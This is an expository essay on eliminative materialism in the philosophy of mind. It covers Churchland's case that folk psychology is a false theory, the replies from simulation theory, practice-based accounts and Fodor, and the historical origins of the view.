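# Eliminative materialism about beliefs and desires, and Stich's retreat from it

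## What eliminative materialism says about beliefs and desires

Eliminative materialism, or eliminativism, is the view that some of the mental states people ordinarily attribute to themselves and others do not exist. Most of the discussion has concerned beliefs and desires. In *Eliminative Materialism*, Stephen Stich illustrates the view by comparing these states to phlogiston and caloric, substances that earlier chemists used to explain burning and heat. Phlogiston never existed. Chemists had posited it as part of a theory of combustion that was badly wrong, and they gave it up when they gave up the theory. Eliminativists think that beliefs and desires belong to a similarly bad theory, the everyday theory of why people act as they do, and that nothing in the brain corresponds to them.

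Many philosophers hold that the mind is nothing more than what goes on in the brain, and nearly all of them assume that beliefs are among the things that go on there. Paul Churchland, Patricia Churchland and, until he changed his mind, Stich did the most to challenge that assumption.

### Propositional attitudes and folk psychology

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* opens with the examples "Galileo believes that the earth moves" and "Pia hopes that it will rain". Each sentence reports a mental state with a verb and a that-clause. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, a term they often credit to Bertrand Russell. The verb gives the attitude, such as believing, hoping, wanting or fearing, and the that-clause gives the content, which is what the state is about. If Pia hopes that it will rain and her neighbour fears that it will, they have different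 attitudes with the same content. Galileo would have put his belief in Italian, but its content was the one an English speaker expresses with "the earth moves". Some reports, such as "Jay wants to avoid Sally", have no explicit that-clause, but it is easy to supply one.

Belief-like and desire-like attitudes relate to the facts differently. A belief is true if the world is the way its content describes, and false otherwise. A desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way its content describes. If Pia hopes for rain and the week stays dry, her hope is unsatisfied, but she has made no mistake in hoping.

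People use these attributions constantly to predict each other. Suppose that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party. Anyone who knows this will expect Jay to stay at home, even without knowing anything about Jay's brain. The prediction relies on a usually unstated generalization that if a person wants something and believes that a certain action is the best way to get it, the person will tend to take that action unless something interferes. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, the paper that set the terms of the modern debate, Churchland (1981) calls the whole body of such lore about how circumstances, inner states and behaviour are connected "folk psychology". "Folk" means only that everyone shares the lore, and the further claim that it amounts to a theory is disputed.

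Daniel Dennett, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that without attitudes such as belief and desire, people would be "baffling ciphers to each other and to ourselves". Promising, blaming, persuading and apologizing all seem to presuppose that people believe and want things, and so does holding a philosophical position, including eliminativism.

### Four expectations about brain science

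If folk psychology is a theory, then the question of how mind relates to body becomes the question of how folk psychology relates to a completed neuroscience. Churchland recasts the main positions in the philosophy of mind as four predictions of how the two theories will turn out to be related.

| Position | Will folk psychology reduce to neuroscience? | What beliefs will turn out to be |
|---|---|---|
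| Identity theory | Yes, smoothly | States of the brain |
| Dualism | No, because it describes a separate, non-physical domain | Non-physical states |
| Functionalism | No, because it describes an abstract organization that different materials can share | Functional states |
| Eliminative materialism | No, because it is too confused and defective | Nothing; there are none |

Functionalism was the most popular of the rival positions when Churchland wrote, and most of his paper argues against it. Functionalists hold that a state counts as the belief that it will rain because of its causal role, which includes what brings it about, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it helps to produce. The material that plays the role does not matter. For example, a spring on a board and a box with a falling door can both be mousetraps because of what they do. If beliefs are like that, creatures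 with quite different insides could share them, and a theory about neurons in particular would leave out what those creatures have in common.

Dualists, functionalists and eliminativists all predict that reduction will fail. Showing that nothing in neuroscience lines up neatly with belief would therefore refute identity theorists, but not dualists or functionalists. Eliminativists differ from all three rivals in thinking that folk psychology is fundamentally wrong about what goes on inside people. The others think it is more or less right, but disagree about what makes it right.

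Eliminativism does not depend on the idea that only neurons matter. Churchland says his position is consistent with functionalism's central claim, that the essence of a thinking system lies in its abstract organization. He predicts that the correct account of that organization, at whatever level scientists give it, will resemble folk psychology about as little as modern chemistry resembles the alchemists' doctrine of four spirits in matter.

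### Reduction and elimination

The difference between reducing a thing and eliminating it is easiest to see in finished cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives an example of each. Physicists once had a theory of light that didn't involve electromagnetism. As the theory of electromagnetic radiation developed, they found that much of what they had thought about light was mistaken or incomplete, but they still held that light existed and concluded that it was a certain sort of electromagnetic radiation. In a reduction like this, a newer theory explains an older one, and scientists keep the older theory's entities by identifying them with something in the newer theory, though they may correct much of the older theory in the process.

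Demons, unlike light, turned out not to exist. People once explained certain kinds of bizarre behaviour by the presence of malevolent spirits. Psychiatrists and neurologists now explain that behaviour in terms of schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome and other disorders, and nothing in their explanations is enough like a malevolent spirit to be identified with one. Eliminativists predict that beliefs will also turn out not to exist, while identity theorists predict that beliefs will be identified with something in a scientific theory, as light was.

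### How the position got its name

The idea that mental words might refer to nothing is older than the term "eliminative materialism". C. D. Broad considered a "pure materialism" of this kind in 1925 and quickly rejected it as self-contradictory. Philosophers began to take the idea seriously through the work of Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" that people's conception of their own minds is an inherited theoretical framework. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes thoughts and sensations, on his account, as similar to the unobservable particles of physics, because both are posited to explain what we observe, which in the case of thoughts and sensations is what people do and say. Sellars was not an eliminativist, since he thought the framework was correct and that people can know their own thoughts directly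 even though those thoughts are posits. But a framework of posits could in principle be false, and other philosophers explored that possibility.

In 1963, Paul Feyerabend argued that common sense conceives of mental processes as non-physical, so if any form of physicalism is true, there are no mental processes as common sense understands them. Histories of eliminative materialism usually list him among its founders for this reason, although a 2021 chapter on his work is titled *Feyerabend Never Was an Eliminative Materialist*.

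W. V. O. Quine's position was harder to classify. In *Word and Object* (1960) he asked why anyone should posit mental states behind behaviour when physiological states would organize the facts equally well: "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" That sounds like elimination, but a page later he asked whether the materialist was repudiating mental states or merely explaining what they are, and he suggested that there was no real difference between the two.

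*Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (Rorty, 1965) has the same ambiguity. Richard Rorty imagined a tribe whose witch-doctors attribute each illness to its own demon, and who see the demons after eating sacred mushrooms. A visitor with modern medicine tells them that germs and viruses cause the illnesses and that the mushrooms cause hallucinations. A witch-doctor can accept all the visitor's evidence and reply that demons and germs always occur together. Rorty thought the visitor's only good answer is that everything is simpler without the demons, and that this is reason enough to say there are none. He proposed that sensations might one day be to brain science what demons now are to medicine. Yet he presented this proposal as a form of the identity theory, writing that what people now call sensations might prove to be nothing but brain processes. That wording leaves it unclear whether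 sensations don't exist, or do exist and are better described as brain processes.

Cornman (1968) coined the name "eliminative materialism" in *On the Elimination of 'Sensations' and Sensations*. He called a theory reductive materialism if it accepts that there are sensations and identifies them with brain processes, and eliminative materialism if it denies that there are any. He noted that Quine had opted for neither, and he read Rorty as a subtle eliminativist, although Rorty labelled his own view differently. Cornman's model of elimination was "Zeus's thunderbolt". People who used that phrase were pointing at a real electrical discharge, but there were no thunderbolts thrown by Zeus. Cornman doubted that sensations could be eliminated in the same way. People use words for sensations to report what they experience as well as to explain behaviour, so a better explanation of the behaviour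 would not by itself leave the words without a use.

William Lycan and George Pappas insisted in 1972 that a materialist must be either an eliminativist, who holds that mental terms refer to nothing, or a reductionist, who holds that they refer to states of the brain. Two years later, Steven Savitt distinguished changes of theory that keep the old theory's entities, as with light, from changes that discard them, as with demons.

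All this while the argument had been mainly about sensations. Rorty had left thoughts out on purpose, because he expected talk about what thoughts mean to raise a host of separate problems. By 1981 Churchland judged that the difficulties over sensations were dissolving and that the resistance to materialism had moved to the propositional attitudes, which many philosophers thought could be neither reduced nor eliminated. He made beliefs and desires the target, and there the main debate has stayed. (Georges Rey, Dennett and others have also argued for eliminating pain or conscious experience, but that is a separate dispute with arguments of its own.)

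### Three claims and one argument

Eliminativists have tended to make three claims together: that a mature science of the mind will not use the notion of belief, that folk psychology is mostly false, and that there are no beliefs. These claims are distinct, and evidence for one need not bear on the others.

A category can be useless to science even if the things in it exist. Botanists have no use for the category of weeds, which depends on what gardeners want and cuts across the natural groupings of plants. This does not show that there are no weeds, or even that gardeners hold many false opinions about them. Some philosophers think that parts of everyday psychology are in this position. Paul Griffiths has argued that "emotion" lumps together automatic reactions such as fear, more reflective states such as jealousy, and patterns that a culture largely constructs, and that psychologists should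 therefore study these separately. Edouard Machery has argued much the same about concepts. Neither has to deny that people are sometimes afraid or that they have a concept of a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts even Stich's 1983 book, subtitled *The Case Against Belief*, as closer to this kind of proposal than to true eliminativism. Dropping a word also does not mean denying that the thing exists. Doctors stopped writing "consumption" on death certificates, but the patients had a real disease, which doctors now call tuberculosis.

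The claim that folk psychology is mostly false is likewise weaker than the claim that there are no beliefs. People can be wrong in many ways about something that exists, as earlier physicists were about light.

Even if beliefs do not exist, scientists may keep talking about them. An instrumentalist, for example, may deny that beliefs exist but still recommend that psychologists talk about them because it is convenient.

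With the claims apart, the eliminativist's argument is short. Its two stated premises are the ones that Stich finds in most versions:

1. Beliefs, desires and the other propositional attitudes are posits of a folk theory, folk psychology.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken.
3. So there are no beliefs or desires.

A posit is something a theory introduces to explain what people observe. Folk psychology is "seriously mistaken" if some of its central claims about what produces behaviour, or some of the things those claims presuppose, are false or incoherent. A few peripheral errors would not be enough. The premises are independent, since a philosopher can agree that folk psychology is a theory and think it a very good one, as Sellars did.

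Churchland did not assert line 3 in 1981. He thought that folk psychology's explanatory failures, long stagnation and isolation from the rest of science made it a serious candidate for elimination, but he added that "we can of course insist on no stronger conclusion at this stage." According to Stich, eliminativists typically conclude both that mature cognitive science will not refer to beliefs and, more strongly, that beliefs do not exist.

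As it stands, though, the argument is not valid. If we replace "beliefs" with "light" and folk psychology with an early theory of optics, both premises may well be true while the conclusion is plainly false. Lycan in 1988 and Stich in 1996 both objected that someone could grant everything the eliminativist says about folk psychology and still have no good reason to accept either conclusion. The argument needs a premise that connects the falsity of a theory with the non-existence of the things it posits, and that premise would have to be about when a word in a mistaken theory still refers to something.

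## Folk psychology as a theory

The eliminativist's first premise is that beliefs and desires are posits of a folk theory. Many people find this odd at first, because nobody remembers learning such a theory, and a father who says his son wants lunch does not seem to be proposing a hypothesis. Churchland replies that common sense has been full of theories. People once took it as fact that a moving object stops unless something pushes it, and that the sphere of the heavens turns once a day. He suspects that we recognize a theory in common sense only when it is ancient and so clearly false that its speculative character is obvious.

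Like Sellars, Horgan and Woodward (1985) defend folk psychology while accepting the premise that it is a theory. In *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, they describe it as "a sort of common-sense theory".

### Numerical and propositional attitudes

Churchland treats the generalizations behind everyday predictions and explanations, such as the one about Jay, as rough laws with the same form as the laws of physics.

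Physicists describe objects with expressions such as "has a mass of *n* kilograms" and "has a temperature of *n* kelvins", which Churchland calls "numerical attitudes". Each has a gap for a number, and filling it gives a specific property, such as having a mass of five kilograms. Relations between the numbers also hold between the properties, so an object with a mass of ten kilograms has twice the mass of one with five. Because the gap can also hold a variable, a physicist can state a single law that covers every mass and every force.

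"Believes that *p*" and "fears that *p*" work the same way, except that the gap takes a proposition, which is the sort of thing a that-clause expresses. Propositions stand in logical relations, such as entailment and inconsistency, where numbers stand in arithmetical ones. Here is a law of motion in plain notation, followed by three of the folk laws that Churchland sets beside it:

- Motion: for all *x*, *m* and *f*, if *x* has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, then *x* accelerates at *f*/*m*.
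- Fear: for all *x* and *p*, if *x* fears that *p*, then *x* desires that not-*p*.
- Inference: for all *x*, *p* and *q*, if *x* believes that *p*, and also believes that if *p* then *q*, then *x* believes that *q*, barring confusion, distraction and the like.
- Action: for all *x*, *p* and *q*, if *x* desires that *p*, believes that if *q* then *p*, and can bring *q* about, then *x* brings *q* about, barring conflicting desires or a preferred way of getting *p*.

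The prediction about Jay comes from the law of action. He wants to avoid Sally (*p*), believes that staying at home (*q*) will achieve this, and is able to stay at home, so he will stay there unless he also wants, say, to see someone else at the party. The same law covers a chess player protecting her queen, just as the law of motion covers both a cricket ball and a planet.

Churchland concludes that folk psychology is "so obviously a theory" that it is a mystery why philosophers took so long to notice. Its laws have exceptions, but so do some laws of physics, such as the classical gas law, which fails at very high pressures. But physicists can specify which pressures are too high, whereas nobody can list everything that "confusion, distraction and the like" covers. Folk psychology is therefore less precise, but it could still be a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology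 as a Theory* (1997) quotes Alex Rosenberg, who finds folk psychology so simple and obvious that "it seems almost preposterous" to call it a theory. Yet Rosenberg also thinks that neuroscience refutes it, so he can hardly deny that it makes claims.

### Meaning, other minds and introspection

Churchland argues that if folk psychology is a theory, its terms get their meaning the way other theoretical terms do. Understanding the word "mass", for example, means knowing how mass is related to force, acceleration and weight; nobody learns the word by having a mass pointed out. On this view, "belief" gets its meaning from the laws that connect beliefs with perceptions, desires, other beliefs and actions.

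Logical behaviourists had held a similar-sounding view, that talk about the mind is really talk about dispositions to behave. Unlike them, Churchland counts the connections among mental states as well as those between mental states and behaviour, and he denies that the laws are true by definition. This denial matters to his argument because if "people who fear *p* desire not-*p*" were true by definition, as "bachelors are unmarried" is, no discovery about the brain could count against it.

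This account gives Churchland an answer to the sceptical problem of how anyone knows that other people have minds. He treats the claim that another person has certain beliefs and desires as an explanatory hypothesis, which is credible to the extent that it explains and predicts what the person does better than rival hypotheses do. The traditional reply was an argument from analogy, in which I infer that your winces go with pain because mine do. That argument is weak because it generalizes from a single case. Churchland's account doesn't require arguing from one's own case, so a Martian with a quite different psychology could reasonably attribute beliefs to human beings.

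The same account makes self-knowledge less secure. If the concept of belief belongs to a theory, then someone who looks inward and reports a belief is applying that theory to her inner states. Churchland describes introspective judgment as an acquired habit of responding to those states with learned concepts, so it can be no more reliable than the concepts themselves. People in antiquity seemed to see the heavens turning because they had learned to describe the sky that way, and they were wrong. Our certainty that we have beliefs could be mistaken in the same way, so an eliminativist need not concede when someone objects that she can tell by introspection that she has them.

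Sellars had shown how such a habit might arise. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, retell his story in three stages. At first, our imaginary ancestors can talk only about public objects and behaviour. Then a genius called Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they are silent, and he explains this by supposing that episodes modelled on speech go on inside them. In the last stage, Jones trains his companions to report their own inner episodes without first observing how they behave. He applauds when a report fits the behavioural evidence and frowns when it doesn't. After enough training, they can say "I am thinking that it will rain" as quickly and confidently as we can. Their reports are still applications of Jones's theory, though, so if the theory is badly wrong, all of them might be false.

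The story, which Sellars did not suppose had happened, is meant to show that people could talk about their minds just as we do and still be using a fallible theory. But Stich and Ravenscroft point out a difficulty. Jones states his theory and teaches it, whereas parents today couldn't say what theory of mind they have taught their children. If our talk rested on a theory like Jones's, we would expect to hear people mention it.

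### A theory in the head or a set of statements

Cognitive scientists often explain a skill by supposing that the brain contains information that guides the skill but that the person cannot consciously consult. Jerry Fodor illustrated the idea in 1968 with a little man in the head who looks up a book on tying shoes and carries out its instructions. A finished psychology would replace the little man with simpler and simpler subordinates, until only operations that the nervous system can perform directly were left. Similarly, English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and linguists such as Noam Chomsky attribute this to tacit knowledge of a grammar. Folk psychology might also be a theory that people use without being able to state it.

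Stich and Ravenscroft noticed that philosophers had been using "folk psychology" both for something like this tacit knowledge and for something quite different. They list five abilities that need explaining. People describe each other as believing and wanting things, explain behaviour in those terms, and predict it. They also anticipate behaviour without putting the prediction into words, as when everyone at a baseball game looks towards the hot-tempered manager after an umpire's decision. Finally, they recognize generalizations about the mind as true, such as that someone who thinks all scorpions are poisonous, and then learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will usually come to think that Henry's pet is poisonous.

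Folk psychology, on what Stich and Ravenscroft call an internal account, is whatever in the head produces these abilities. On an external account, it is the collection of generalizations that people accept, or a tidy theory from which those generalizations follow, and neither need be in anyone's head. The internal and external versions are unlikely to match. People would agree to endlessly many statements like the one about the scorpion, far too many to store one by one. But the principles they can put into words are probably too few to explain how they predict each other so well.

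The eliminativist's second premise is that folk psychology is seriously mistaken, and only something that makes claims can be mistaken. Whether the argument can start therefore depends on which of these things "folk psychology" names:

| What "folk psychology" names | Account | Can it be false? |
|---|---|---|
| The generalizations about the mind that people readily accept | External | Yes |
| A theory that systematizes those generalizations | External | Yes, but several theories may do this equally well |
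| Stored generalizations, with rules for applying them | Internal | Yes, as regards the generalizations |
| A network or mental model that translates into sentences in one well-motivated way | Internal | Yes |
| Stored rules and nothing else | Internal | No |
| A network or mental model with no such translation | Internal | No |

A store of rules cannot be false because rules are instructions. A bread recipe may produce terrible bread, but "knead for ten minutes" is neither true nor false. If the brain predicts behaviour by following rules alone, then on an internal account the eliminativist has no false theory to expose. The same holds if the brain uses a network of simple connected units or a mental model, and there is no principled way to translate either into sentences. Eliminativists who adopt an internal account must therefore assume that the brain does not work in any of these ways.

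The bet may be safer than it looks. Stich and Ravenscroft admit in a footnote that rules, or the concepts in them, may presuppose false claims. An instruction to expect people to do what they believe will get them what they want would be hard to justify if nobody believed or wanted anything. As for networks, Churchland later stopped thinking of theories mainly as sets of sentences. McCauley (2013), in *Brainwork*, describes him as using a "prototype activation" model of how the brain represents things to rethink what theories and explanations are. Heidi Maibom, Peter Godfrey-Smith and others have suggested that folk psychology works with models whose structure resembles that of their targets. A model can fit its target badly even if no sentence expresses what it represents, much as a street map can be wrong without containing any sentences. Eliminativists could therefore restate the second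 premise in terms of inaccuracy, but they would then need to show that the model is inaccurate, and Churchland's written laws would no longer be direct evidence of what it contains.

On external accounts, folk psychology can be false, as the eliminativist needs, but Stich and Ravenscroft doubt that it is worth attacking. The generalizations people endorse may have little to do with how they predict behaviour, and there may be no single best way to systematize them. The first objection seems to me the weaker. David Lewis held that the platitudes about the mind that everyone accepts, and knows that everyone else accepts, define words such as "belief". If he was right, serious errors in the platitudes cast doubt on whether beliefs exist, whether or not the brain uses those platitudes.

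The second complaint is harder to answer because it is unclear whose platitudes count. Lewis thought that claims about what people commonly believe were empirical, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his own theory probably influenced his view of what common sense contains. The encyclopedia also reports that people in many Pacific societies say it is impossible, or at least very hard, to know what others think or feel. Someone would have to find out what ordinary people accept before concluding that folk psychology is false.

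### Norms of rationality

Churchland attributes to Dennett an objection that treats folk psychology as an ideal of rational thought. On this view, the law of inference sets out how a rational person thinks, so a distracted person who fails to draw the conclusion falls short of the standard but does not refute the law. A theory of neurons could not replace this standard, because we cannot derive what it would be rational to believe from a description of what the brain does, and because rationality concerns relations among beliefs and desires.

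In reply, Churchland writes out the classical gas law in the same form as his folk laws. If a quantity μ of gas has pressure *P* and volume *V*, then, unless its pressure or density is very high, its temperature is *PV*/μ*R*, where *R* is a constant. This law depends on arithmetical relations between numbers, just as the law of inference depends on logical relations between propositions. Nobody thinks that a gas ought to have the temperature it has. Churchland argues that logical relations are as objective as arithmetical ones, so a law that uses them need not be a norm.

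He thinks that folk psychology looks normative only because we happen to value most of the patterns it describes. We don't value all of them. For example, another of his folk laws is that someone who wants something with all his heart, and learns that it won't happen, will be shattered unless he has unusual strength of character, and nobody considers being shattered an ideal. He adds that the folk laws attribute only minimal rationality to people, not ideal rationality, so human irrationality doesn't explain most of folk psychology's failures. If those laws are replaced, he expects people to keep judging thought as better or worse, but by standards that a mature neuroscience has helped them form.

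The comparison with the gas law defeats the simple argument that folk psychology is normative because logic is. It is less effective against a version that the encyclopedia associates with Donald Davidson, in which we apply the norms when deciding what someone believes. If a colleague says something absurd, we usually look for a reasonable interpretation of her words before attributing an absurd belief to her. Physicists do not apply a standard of reasonableness when they measure the temperature of a gas.

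This is a real difference, but it does not clearly help the defender of belief. An attribution that relies on norms can still be a claim about what caused someone's behaviour. Some philosophers have also concluded from the role of such norms that folk psychology is unfit for scientific use, which an eliminativist would welcome.

### Understanding others by simulation

Suppose you want to predict what a friend will do when she finds that her train is cancelled. You could apply a theory of how people with her beliefs and desires behave, or you could imagine being in her place, with her appointment to keep and her dislike of buses, and notice what you decide to do. In the 1980s Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman argued that people understand each other largely in the second way. According to their simulation theory, you feed pretend beliefs and desires into your own decision-making system, let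 it run without acting on the result, and take its output as a prediction of what the other person will do. The method works if you have imagined her state of mind correctly and her system is enough like yours. You don't need to know any laws about how the system operates, just as you don't need to know how a machine works to find out what it does by running a copy of it.

Several philosophers thought that simulation theory, if true, would refute eliminativism. They reasoned that if our everyday explanations don't rely on a theory, they can't rely on a false one. Stich argued this way with Shaun Nichols in 1992. He rejected the argument two years later, with Ravenscroft, whose arguments he credited with helping to change his mind. Simulation theorists deny that people have a folk theory in their heads, but they don't deny that people accept generalizations about belief and desire, or that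 someone could systematize those generalizations into a theory. On an external account, that theory would be folk psychology, and it might be badly wrong. So if simulation theory is true, eliminativists only have to adopt an external account.

Goldman's own account of simulation gives another reason to agree with them. He distinguishes three stages, which are choosing someone to understand, running the simulation, and attributing the resulting state to that person. In the last stage, the simulator must classify the state as, for instance, a belief that the bus leaves from stand 25. This classification uses the concept of belief, and eliminativists object that nothing fits that concept.

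Whether simulation theory is true is a separate question, and the experiments on it are hard to interpret. In the original false-belief test, from 1983, children watched a puppet named Maxi see his chocolate put in one cupboard. His mother then moved it to another while he was away. When the experimenters asked where Maxi would look, none of the children between three and four answered correctly. Many psychologists inferred that children of that age lack the concept of belief, which fits the idea that they are still building a theory of mind. Later researchers used nonverbal versions and reported success in infants as young as 13 months. Some now argue that infants already have the concept and that older children fail for other reasons, such as limited memory or language. Stich and Ravenscroft themselves think that simulation theory does rather badly at explaining the evidence about how children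 acquire and use these skills. Other philosophers have adopted hybrid accounts, in which people use both a theory and simulation.

### A practice without a theory

In *Mental Attitudes and Common Sense Psychology*, Radu Bogdan rejects the premise that folk psychology is a theory for a different reason. He argues that making sense of people is a skill, and compares it to driving. A driver needs concepts such as speed and braking, and rules of thumb about wet roads, but she does not study cars or have a theory of them. A cat that hunts well must be sensitive to how mice behave, but it has no theory of mice. In the same way, people use whatever they know about a particular person and situation to work out what that person has in mind. Bogdan calls this "psychopraxis" because he thinks it is entirely practice and involves no theory.

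Bogdan does not dispute that Churchland's laws exist, but he divides them into two kinds. The law of fear holds because of how the attitudes of fear and desire are built, whatever their content, while the law of inference holds because belief tracks a rule of logic. He is willing to leave the first kind to scientists and allows that common sense may be wrong about it. He says ordinary people are mainly interested in what someone is thinking, which depends so much on what she already knows and expects that no one could derive it from a general law.

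Van der Burg and Eardley quote Churchland's general answer to the claim that folk psychology is a practice. He says that better chemical theory has improved chemical practice, and he hopes that better psychological theory will likewise improve how people deal with each other. Van der Burg and Eardley think this commits him to more than he admits, since a completed neuroscience could displace folk psychology only if people had some way to use it.

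Eliminativists can also attack much of Bogdan's own account. He insists that a practice can succeed systematically only if its concepts capture something real, and he holds that the states common sense attributes to people are real and causally active in their heads, which eliminativists deny. Driving does not raise the same problem, because drivers can see the brake pedal, whereas nobody has seen a belief. If Bogdan is right that people rely on skill, then Churchland is wrong about how they arrive at their explanations, but the explanations still mention hidden causes. The argument from success also needs care, since alchemists had working recipes and were wrong about why they worked.

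A philosopher could avoid this problem by denying that the practice is mainly meant to describe anything. Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki, for instance, have argued that folk psychology primarily regulates people. On their view, we make ourselves easier to predict by teaching children to give reasons and by holding each other to what we say we believe. Eliminativists usually concede that talk of belief and desire has such uses, and that people also use it to warn, promise and congratulate, but they reply that people still use it to explain. Someone who says that Henry VIII divorced Catherine of Aragon because he wanted a male heir is making a claim about why something happened, and if there are no desires, the claim is false.

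## The Churchlands' case that folk psychology is false

The eliminativist's second premise is that folk psychology is seriously mistaken. Most people find this hard to accept because folk psychology works so well. Paul Churchland grants that people explain and predict one another with a good deal of success, and that success is ordinarily a reason to trust a theory. But he thinks a fair assessment must also consider what the theory fails to explain, whether it has improved over time, and how well it fits with established theories of related subjects. In his view, folk psychology does badly on all three counts.

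### Predictive success

Jerry Fodor gave a well-known version of the argument from success in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He imagined a stranger phoning him in New York to ask if he would lecture in Arizona the following Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be on the three o'clock flight. The stranger can now work out where Fodor will be several days later, and such predictions are nearly always right. Fodor remarked that if we could predict the weather this reliably, nobody would ever get wet feet, although the causes of weather must be far simpler than those of behaviour.

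The obvious explanation is that Fodor wants to give the lecture, believes that the flight will get him there, and acts accordingly. Churchland suspects, however, that folk psychology owes its success largely to "selective application and forced interpretation". People rely on it where it works, and when a prediction fails they can change what they attribute to the person rather than the theory. If Fodor doesn't turn up, his host may decide that he forgot, or that he never really meant to come. Scientists sometimes do this for good reasons. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and posited another planet, but they could look for Neptune with a telescope. Fodor's host can ask him what happened, but Fodor will also answer in terms of beliefs and desires.

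The host might make her prediction without attributing beliefs to Fodor, by relying on the rule that people who say they will take a flight usually take it. But suppose she emails Fodor to cancel the lecture. She will now expect him to stay at home if he has read the message and to fly if he hasn't, and the rule doesn't distinguish the two cases. Talk of belief therefore seems to track some real difference between a Fodor who has read the message and one who hasn't. But folk psychology could still describe that difference incorrectly. Ptolemy's followers predicted the positions of the planets quite accurately by supposing that the planets moved on circles carried by other circles, even though no such circles exist.

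### What folk psychology does not explain

Churchland lists many things that folk psychology leaves mysterious, including mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, and the purpose of sleep, which takes up a third of people's lives. Folk psychology also does not explain how a fielder catches a ball on the run, or how someone hits a moving car with a snowball. A person's beliefs and desires do not explain how the brain constructs a three-dimensional scene from slight differences between two flat images on the retinas, or how it retrieves a relevant memory almost instantly.

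Churchland thinks folk psychology's failure to explain learning is especially serious. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring, storing and rearranging propositional attitudes. But a child must also learn how to form, store and use a large stock of attitudes, and she can't do this by using a skill she doesn't yet have. Churchland concludes that folk psychology cannot even address the most basic kind of learning. He thinks this and folk psychology's other failures show that it is superficial and make its falsity a real possibility, but he does not claim that they show it is false.

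Horgan and Woodward reply that psychologists have developed detailed theories of perception, memory and learning with concepts that clearly descend from belief and desire, and that Churchland does not show that those theories explain nothing. They also reply that he has no right to decide in advance what a theory of human action should cover. Early students of optics thought their theories had to account for facts that we now assign to the physiology and psychology of vision, and this held optics back. Similarly, eighteenth-century chemists used the same factors to explain why metals are shiny and easy to stretch and how they form compounds. Lavoisier explained only the compounds, and critics complained that his theory covered less than the old one. Andy Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, likewise finds it plausible that everyday talk about beliefs was never meant to explain learning.

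This defence works well for sleep and for catching balls. It works less well for mental illness, since people do try to understand why a frightened man has barricaded his door. They can say that he thinks his neighbours want to poison him, but they can't say why no amount of evidence changes his mind. Folk psychology therefore fails to explain something that it is supposed to explain. But the claims of an incomplete theory can still be true. To show that folk psychology is false, Churchland needs cases where it gives a wrong answer, and in most of his examples it doesn't give an answer at all.

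### Thinking without language

Learning comes closest to being a case of the kind he needs, and Patricia Churchland had been working on it for some time. She criticized Fodor's account of how children learn language in a 1978 paper, and developed her objections to sentence-like states in a paper of 1980 and in her book *Neurophilosophy* (1986). Her target was the idea that thinking consists basically in having and combining states with the structure of sentences. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

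1. Infants and other animals learn, remember and solve problems, although they have no language.
2. Adult human brains develop from infant brains, and human brains evolved from those of animals without language.
3. It is therefore likely that much adult thinking works in the same way as the thinking of infants and animals.
4. So states modelled on sentences are unlikely to be the basic form of thought, even in adults.

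Paul Churchland argues similarly that speaking is just one of the many skills people learn, and that the brain is already capable of vigorous cognitive activity when it learns to speak. Evolution shaped the brain for many purposes, and language was the latest of them. He therefore sees no reason to model a theory of thought on the elements of language.

Fodor's answer was that infants and animals do have sentence-like states. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he held that every thinking creature is born with an inner code with its own grammar. A child learns the word "dog" by forming the hypothesis, in this code, that the word applies to dogs, and then testing it against what she hears. The code must therefore already be able to express the meaning of any word she learns. As Clark presents the dispute, Fodor leaves it to evolution to explain where new ways of representing the world come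 from. Clark agrees with both Churchlands that this only postpones the problem, since people do seem to acquire new ways of representing things during their lives.

Patricia Churchland also doubted that anyone would find sentence-like structure in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts discrete symbols combined by a grammar with the electrical impulses, firing rates and spreading activation found in the brain. Zenon Pylyshyn replied that neurons are the wrong place to look. An engineer who inspected a computer's circuits wouldn't see the symbols its program manipulates either, because those symbols belong to a more abstract description of the machine.

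Other philosophers saw no need to defend Fodor. Dennett found it curious to try to refute folk psychology by showing that Fodor was mistaken. Clark points out that people use sentences to describe geology and cooking without supposing that rocks or stews have the structure of sentences. If he says that Pepa believes that the sun will shine, he uses a sentence to specify her state of mind without claiming that there is a sentence in her head. People also readily say that a dog thinks its owner is at the door, though few suppose that the dog has a grammar. Patricia Churchland's argument is strong against the view that thought is basically sentence-like, but it counts against folk psychology only if ordinary people are committed to that view, and the dog example suggests that they aren't.

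### Twenty-five centuries without progress

Paul Churchland's second ground is historical. He describes the history of folk psychology as one of "retreat, infertility, and decadence". People once applied the theory literally to most of nature. Churchland mentions the anger of the wind, the jealousy of the moon, the generosity of the river, and the sacrifices that people made to placate the gods. People have restricted the theory to human beings and the higher animals only in the last two or three thousand years. Even there, he says, we use essentially the folk psychology of the ancient Greeks, and we are hardly better than Sophocles at explaining what people do. Because the theory has so many unsolved problems, Churchland counts this lack of change against it. He calls it a "degenerating" research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for one that no longer produces successful new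 predictions.

That people now use folk psychology to explain fewer things than they once did is weak evidence that it is false. When people stopped attributing anger to the wind, they corrected a mistake about the wind, but their understanding of anger may have been correct.

Horgan and Woodward dispute the claim that folk psychology has stagnated. They suggest that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were more inclined to explain actions by lasting character traits, whereas people in the twentieth century often pointed to the person's situation. They invite readers to compare Jane Austen's novels with John Barth's, and cite psychological research suggesting that the later style of explanation is more accurate. People have also become more willing to attribute unconscious beliefs and motives to each other.

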